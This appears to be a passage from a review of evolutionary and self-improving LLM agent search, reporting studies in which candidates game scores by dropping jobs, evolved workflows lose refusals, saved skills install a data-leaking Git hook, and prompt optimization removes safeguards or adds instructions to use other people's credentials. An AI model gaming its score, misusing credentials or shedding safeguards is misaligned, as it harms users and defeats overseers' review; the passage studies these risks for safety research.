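Reviewers who read only the winning program can miss faults that influenced the search and later disappeared. Suppose a scheduling program gets a high score by dropping jobs, and its descendants displace every other approach. A later edit restores the jobs and makes the program fast enough to keep its lead. The winner is valid and its code contains no trace of the exploit, but its approach won because of a false score, and the search may have deleted a better one.

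The winning policy in CacheCraft that scored only 27.0 after its repair is a partial example. Someone who saw only the repaired code would find a poor ranking rule but couldn't tell that the missing slice had hidden the rule's faults.

This kind of review requires the system to keep old candidates that selection no longer uses. CacheCraft's long search did not keep the last top-scoring candidate whose score was legitimate.

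Software can help review a large archive. Poudel and colleagues collected 953 distinct programs from their searches and picked out 621 that were simple weighted sums. They measured what share of its weight each program gave to the three signals in their published policy. In all 13 runs they analysed, the average share rose between the first generation and the last. A reviewer could track an unwanted trait in the same way, but would have to know which trait to look for.

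### Growing code

Candidates often get longer during a search, so later ones take more time to read. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that both the programs in its runs and the prompts containing them grew. In AlphaEvolve's search for matrix multiplication methods, the 15 mutations that Novikov and colleagues print added a net 150 lines to the initial program.

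Longer code can still be clear. Many of the added lines have comments explaining their purpose, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's marker edit shows that such comments can mislead. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that the evolved programs in all ten of its case studies were easy to understand. Those programs were mostly the core of a scheduler or a similar component, and the people reading them were experts who had set up the tasks. Understanding a program's main idea is also easier than noticing that it skips a few transactions. The paper leaves open how to keep code readable when a search changes several components at once.

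Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying agents could develop internal logic too complex for people to oversee. Their own run was short enough for them to monitor the code changes, and they found no harmful behaviour in the agents.

### Traits outside the score

Even a short, readable candidate can have unexpected effects. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve at their tasks. One experiment used AFlow, which applies the usual search loop to the code of agent workflows.

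The search started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B answered a programming question. It ran for 20 iterations and scored workflows only on how many short programming problems they solved. The researchers then gave the first and best workflows a separate set of requests for harmful code. They also tried adding a safety instruction to the best one:

| | First workflow | Best workflow | Best workflow with safety instruction |
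|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the best workflow, the model wrote three independent solutions and then combined them into a final answer. Nothing in this design mentions safety, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. But the last step favoured detailed solutions. In one case, it selected a program that really communicated with an attacker's server rather than one that only printed messages simulating this.

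Another possible reason is that the final step always picks an answer over a refusal when it has one. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. But three attempts by the same model at a low randomness setting are not independent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment covered one model and one winning workflow. It didn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of asking three times, so an engineer who built the same workflow by hand might have caused the same drop. The search selected the design because it solved more problems, and nothing in the score would have counted against the design.

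Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write tools and save them for later. In each of 25 cases, the agent created a tool for an ordinary first task, then faced a second task where carelessness would be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks compressed files and then use it on a file designed to overwrite system data. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, with an average of 65.5%. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

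These tool results show that a tool can work perfectly on the task it was made for and still be unsafe to reuse. They don't show that evolution made the agents less safe, because there was no earlier version to compare them with and the researchers had designed every case around a known type of vulnerability.

A third experiment did compare an agent's refusals before and after. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. When told to treat the strategies as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9%.

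### Related findings from 2026

Later studies found similar effects in related systems, although none of those described here repeated the workflow experiment. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which stored experience changed an agent's response from safe to unsafe. Even harmless experience could have this effect, because records of completed tasks make the agent more likely to act when it should refuse.

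*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies *skills*, written procedures that an agent saves and reuses. In its main example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The hook sends private settings files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard one. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the one that leaks data.

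One study tested 21 combinations of agent software and methods for evolving skills. Each agent worked through alternating groups of malicious and ordinary tasks, and only its skill library carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during ordinary tasks in a new session. Evolving skills improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so choosing a method only by its usefulness would miss the risk. All the agents used the same language model, and nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence came from an attacker, so the results don't show how often unsafe skills would arise in normal use.

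Training the model during the search may have a similar effect and leave less for people to read. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of models from three families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training.

### Safeguards that backed each other up

A search can also remove a safeguard without causing visible harm at the time. Liu and Long (2026) tested this in *Masked Erosion* with an agent that used simulated apps on behalf of several people. Its notes contained login details, some belonging to the wrong person. Four written safeguards protected against misuse, including a label naming each login's owner and an instruction to check a login before using it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of these two was enough by itself, so deleting only one of them made almost no measurable difference.

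In most of the experiments, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard at a time and let an automatic rule decide whether to accept the deletion. The table shows four of these rules, with six runs each. A run counts as having lost protection if the agent misused logins more than 5% of the time when running on DeepSeek. The last column shows the average misuse rate when the researchers gave the final instructions to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

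| An edit is accepted if the agent… | Runs that lost protection | Misuse with weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Solves more tasks and passes a large safety audit | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Solves more tasks and would stay safe if any one remaining safeguard failed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Solves significantly more tasks, by a statistical test | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The safety audit kept the agent safe with its current model but did not stop redundant safeguards from being removed. The weaker model relied mainly on the ownership labels, so instructions without those labels were dangerous for it, even if DeepSeek could follow them safely.

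The statistical test worked well here because deleting a safeguard had little real effect on the number of tasks solved. In a second environment, safeguards used steps that the agent needed to finish its tasks, and 7 of 12 runs lost protection despite the test. Testing on more tasks could make this worse. When one safeguard moderately hindered the agent, all six runs that tested edits on 20 tasks kept their protection, while all six that used 40 tasks lost it, because the larger test could detect the small gain from deleting the safeguard.

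These experiments show which deletions each rule lets through, but not how often a real search would propose them. Switching to two stronger models did much less harm than switching to weaker ones.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

So and colleagues also ran GEPA on the same agent three times without planting any deletions. All three final prompts kept the login rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. But GEPA had changed the notes template in two of the prompts, adding an instruction to "use these exact credentials" to log in as the named owner whenever needed. With the weaker model, these two prompts led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original prompt.

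The instruction is in plain English, so anyone who read the whole prompt could have seen it. A reviewer who compared only the safety rules with the originals would have found no change. The language model that judged the edits marked every safeguard as intact. It also raised false alarms. Of 17 rewrites it flagged as weakening a check, 13 had made the rule stricter.

Reviewers still need to read the rest of a prompt even if its safety rules can't change. In four other runs, the researchers restored the original safety text after every edit. One of the final prompts still gained a tip, outside the protected text, that advised against extra account checks.

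People can recognise harmful behaviour when they are looking for it. In the study by Mao and colleagues, three annotators judged harm in 450 records of agents at work, chosen for that purpose, and any two of them agreed about 94% of the time. A reviewer approving an evolved prompt, however, has to find one risky sentence among many useful ones, often with no sign that anything is wrong.
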